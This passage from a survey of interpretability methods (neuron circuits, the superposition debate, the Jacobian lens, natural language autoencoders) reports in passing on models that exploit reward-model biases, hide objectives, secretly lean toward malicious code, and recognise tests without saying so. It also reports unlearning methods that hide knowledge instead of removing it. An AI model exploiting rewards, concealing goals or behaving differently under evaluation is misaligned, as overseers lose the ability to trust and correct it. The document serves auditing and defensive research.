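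The halving prevents double counting. A neuron in a Llama model multiplies a gate by a second value. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients credits each with 3, for the correct total of 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in these experiments.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with the subject–verb agreement sentences from Sparse Feature Circuits. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of SAE features from the same MLPs were no smaller. The results also held when the researchers compared each activation with zero instead of using contrasting sentences.

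These circuits cover only the MLPs, and attention kept running normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The sentences follow four fixed templates, and less regular behaviour may need many more neurons. The experiment doesn't contradict the 2025 result, because it measures how many neurons matter, not how easy they are to label.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment on cities, states and capitals, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer. So finding an unstated middle step doesn't always require a cross-layer transcoder.

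### The case against superposition

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image model, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

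InceptionV1's last layer was also notoriously hard to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, smaller networks should do so more. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, but the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts instead. For example, one neuron might cover many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each.

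According to Cammarata, most neurons that still look mixed developed through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its original role to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By comparison, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. A neuron for the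 Titanic, for instance, also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines.

The image experiments are good evidence that neurons can be hard to label for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions, but they are weaker evidence about the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, and all of them write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output directions therefore have to overlap, even if each neuron is easy to label.

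### Sparsity and descriptions in a large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

That rise is small but not negligible. A loss of 2.0 would become about 2.06. If every tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.3, this rise is equivalent to training with a little over a third less compute.

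Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and how its output affects later neurons, and grouped its activations into "modes" with similar roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

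They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the passages that didn't activate it were random text, so the test was unlikely to catch descriptions that were too broad.

A harder test was to remove a neuron, have a language model predict its strong activations from the description, and insert those predictions in its place. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions are therefore informative about strong activations, but less so about weak ones.

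### What neurons write, and what that is good for

A neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and still make the same contribution in each. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" both when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). The neuron's existing automated label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John.

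Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a direction makes more likely later. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure counts cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

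Facts were still spread across neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. However, most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tried using neurons for safety work on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from their activating passages, labels and output words, without labelled training examples. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) had already used neuron activations to predict whether a model was about to write something harmful, though it selected its neurons differently.

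Neurons are also convenient for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the same neuron exists in both versions. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and concluded that most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead.

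### Does one job per neuron explain anything?

The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to measure how many neurons each must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

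| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. An SAE typically describes a token with tens or hundreds of features per layer, but replacing every MLP with sparse features would raise loss by much more than 2.9%.

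The Goodfire result also looks less extreme once the whole MLP is counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one "shared" expert, which is active on every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before they reach an expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. The team has not yet checked this on the model Goodfire used.

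The choice of text could matter just as much. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what text the Goodfire results came from, since interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves unexpectedly. The post suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes comparing the explanation with the simple baseline of predicting the model's behaviour by reading the prompt. The choice of dataset has misled researchers before, about neurons in BERT.

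A more basic objection is that one main job per neuron would not be an explanation. Knowing that a neuron adds something about boats doesn't tell us why it mattered to an answer or how it combined with thousands of others. The neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement come closer, because they identify which neurons the answer depends on. The definition of a job is also broad. "iy" and "do it yourself" count as related because one grew out of the other during training, but anyone using that neuron as a detector would need to know about both.

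### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores what later layers do to a direction. Query Lens includes later layers, but its results change with the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which averages the effects of later layers over many prompts:

1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts resembling its pretraining text.
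2. At a chosen layer $\ell$ and token $t$, compute how a small change in the activation vector would change the final residual stream at that token and every later token $t'$.
3. Average the resulting matrices over tokens and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right].$$

4. To read an activation vector $x$, compute $J_\ell x$, normalise it, multiply by the unembedding matrix, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

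If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The method requires no training, and the averaging is done only once per model. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, and its dot product with a feature's decoder direction indicates how strongly the feature tends to promote that token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens this way, and also rewrites a direction as a sum of a few token directions with positive weights. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a limit of 25 token directions for sums that represent whole activation vectors. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of all such sparse sums the J-space.

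The average can hide a strong effect. If a direction makes "yes" more likely on half the prompts and equally less likely on the other half, the lens shows nothing. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, showed that the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ is how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is how consistent it is across contexts. Both consistencies run from 0 to 1. A direction with an effect of 4 and consistencies of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.4, while one with an effect of 1 and consistencies of 0.9 scores 0.81. The lens therefore probably scores features that copy a word from the prompt too low, since their effect depends on the word.

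The formula doesn't include how much of the activations' variance lies along $v$. That fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-space accounts for only a small part of the variance. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the average matrix could be quite different from the matrices for individual prompts.

The lens has nevertheless been informative in audits. In safety tests of Claude models, it showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" that didn't appear in the output. Sometimes it showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise absent. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code.

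Researchers can test a readout by swapping an activation vector's components along two token directions and leaving the rest unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the entire J-space. The model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning, so these representations affect more than the choice of the next word. Ferreira da Silva reports that many of the main J-lens results also hold for the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

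A dictionary can reveal things that the J-lens misses. The basic lens has directions only for single tokens, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. It could miss information that a model uses but is unlikely to put into words, such as the length of a line of text. It also doesn't show which earlier features produced a word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that computes a separate matrix for each cluster of activations and gives little weight to the noisy clusters. In their preliminary tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

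### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation vector in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the vector in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description $s$ of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Both train to reduce the error

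$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the reconstructor. This is an SAE's reconstruction loss with a paragraph in place of the feature activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Starting from unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. The NLA explained 30–40% of the variance after this stage and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. The descriptions may have inherited biases from Claude's guesses.

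The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two parts could in principle have developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning. A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain invented details, such as the name of a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

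Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLAs' descriptions showed that the model had been representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, so the researchers looked for, and found, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

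In another case, the model reported 491 as the answer to an arithmetic problem even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and looked back at its own result. An attribution graph confirmed this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

NLAs also picked up signs that the model thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses were counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model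 believes it is being tested.

The most direct comparison between NLAs and SAEs used a version of the hidden-objective model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. AI agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA were able to discover that it was exploiting known biases in reward models. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success in any setting. The SAEs revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

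This weakens the argument that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown causes, but the result comes from one model and one SAE. The SAE's training text was general and didn't include the documents describing the biases. The NLA's training text didn't include them either, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned from them. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. Agents also did well when they could only search the pretraining data and had no NLA.

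An NLA can't show which part of a vector led to a particular claim, and the verbaliser may add inferences that aren't in the vector. SAE features are simple functions of the vector, so they leave much less room for invention. NLAs also don't show how a model combines information across layers, so researchers still need a circuit made of features or neurons for that.

### Comparing the four approaches

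| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Causal testing | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dictionary | About 12 hours on one A100 for a modest SAE; thousands of H100 hours for a large CLT; little per token afterwards | Concepts common enough in the training text; leaves a reconstruction error | Change single features; trace chains of them | Every feature needs a label, which may be wrong |
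| Raw neurons | No training, but very many neurons to label | Everything the MLPs write, but not attention | Change single neurons, with no reconstruction error | Labels needed; thousands of neurons may matter on one token |
| Jacobian lens | One average over 1,000 prompts | Mostly single words with consistent effects; poor in early layers | Swap or remove word directions | Immediate, as a ranked list of words |
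| Natural language autoencoder | About 580 H100 hours of reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B, then roughly 500 generated tokens per vector | Whatever the two models can put into words | Edit the description and steer with the difference | Easiest, but includes false details |

The compute an NLA needs rises quickly with the amount of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, whereas a trained SAE can run on every token. Steering by editing an NLA's descriptions is also unreliable. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme, the edit had the intended effect about half the time.

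For a new question about an open model, the J-lens and neurons are sensible places to start, since both can be tried before training anything. An NLA is worth the effort when a transcript is puzzling and nobody knows what to ask. Its descriptions are best used as leads. For the answer of 491, for example, the attribution graph provided the evidence about how the model reached it.
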